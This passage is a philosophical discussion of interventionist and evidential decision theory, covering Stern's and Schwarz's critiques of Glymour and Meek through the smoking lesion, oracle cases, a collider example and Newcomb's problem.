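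Stern also finds a gap in the claim that I must be independent of the lesion. The graph guarantees independence in the objective chances, but a person unsure of the chances can still treat one variable as evidence about the other. Suppose two weather forecasters agree that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are independent, but one puts the chance of each at 80% and the other at 40%. You know that one of them is right, and you think each is equally likely to be. At first you should think bad air 60% likely. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should trust the first forecaster more and raise the probability of bad air to 67%.

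Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, applies the point to an agent who is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she will intervene to smoke and the chance that she will get cancer are both 90%, and on the other, both are 10%. Each hypothesis treats the two events as independent. But her probability of cancer is 50% before she chooses and 82% given that she intervenes to smoke, so Jeffrey's formula again advises her to abstain because abstaining is evidence of a lower risk.

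Stern's remedy is a strict view of choice, on which all options must have equal chances just before a genuine choice. In Schwarz's example, both hypotheses would then have to give smoking the same chance as not smoking, so her choice would not be evidence for either, and her probability of cancer would stay at 50%. Stern concedes that this looks naive, because genes, upbringing or personality often dispose people towards one option before they decide. The lesion is such an influence, since it makes people four times as likely to smoke.

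### Decisions with information about the future

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended Glymour and Meek's idea to decisions that involve crystal balls or time travellers. In one such story, by the philosopher Andy Egan, a time traveller could go back to stop the burning of the Library of Alexandria, but knows that it burned. Stern attributes to Hitchcock a "causal decision metatheory", according to which people who disagree about a decision should each draw the causal model they have in mind and state exactly what question they are using it to answer.

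Stern gives a simpler case in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told you that your lungs will blacken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lungs blacken in 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and that 30% of people with black lungs get cancer, compared with 5% of everyone else. Before you hear the oracle, your chance of cancer is 20% if you smoke and 10% if you don't. Even after hearing the oracle, some causal theorists would count that difference against smoking, because the chance of cancer would be higher if you smoked. But if the oracle is right, your chance is 30% whether or not you smoke. Stern follows Hitchcock in accepting the intuition that cancer is then no reason to abstain.

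We get that answer by doing the graph surgery first and conditioning on the oracle's information afterwards. The same procedure gives a wrong answer in another of Stern's cases. A pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. Suppose that each always causes low birth weight, that nothing else does, and that 10% of babies have the condition. The procedure then gives a 10% chance that her baby has the condition if she smokes and a 100% chance if she doesn't. Smoking seems to protect the baby, although nothing she does now can change its genes.

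Low birth weight is a collider between the intervention and the condition, and the oracle has in effect conditioned on it. Treating the choice as an intervention therefore does not always remove a misleading association. Stern proposes a different way of updating on information about the future, and admits that it also needs a different conception of choice in these cases. He thinks the method may be useful in some everyday decisions too.

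### Whether a deliberate choice cuts the arrow

Schwarz's main objection to Glymour and Meek also applies to ordinary choices. A person who thinks hard and then decides intervenes in the everyday sense, but not necessarily in the technical one, because her decision may depend on the act's other causes.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is sometimes wrong only because it has incomplete information about people, whose dispositions fully determine what they do. Then the choice has no independent cause and no intervention is available, but the agent still has to decide. Schwarz adds that robots also face decisions, and hardly anyone thinks their choices are free of prior causes.

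Independent causes can also exist but be useless for deciding. If random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes made her reach for one box, they would count as interventions, because they are independent of her disposition. But she does not control them, so the outcome when they move her hand is a poor guide to what she should decide.

Causal theorists can answer that do(T=t), on Pearl's reading, is a supposition and doesn't describe how the choice comes about. The woman deciding about smoking can suppose it even while her lesion is influencing her. This seems right as a reading of the operator, and it means that the causal calculation doesn't depend on whether she has the power to intervene. But causal theorists who answer this way can no longer settle the dispute with a fact about how people choose, as Glymour and Meek hoped to do. The evidential theorist can ask why the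 woman should suppose that her act is cut off from its causes when she knows that it isn't.

Schwarz prefers to drop interventions and return to Lewis's formula, with causal models as the hypotheses K. In Newcomb's problem there are two models, one in which the million is certainly in the box and one in which it certainly isn't. The agent calculates the value of each act within each model, weights the results by the probability she gives each model before choosing, and finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. An evidential theorist will object that the weights stay the same whichever act she is considering, although she knows that people who take one box nearly always find the million.
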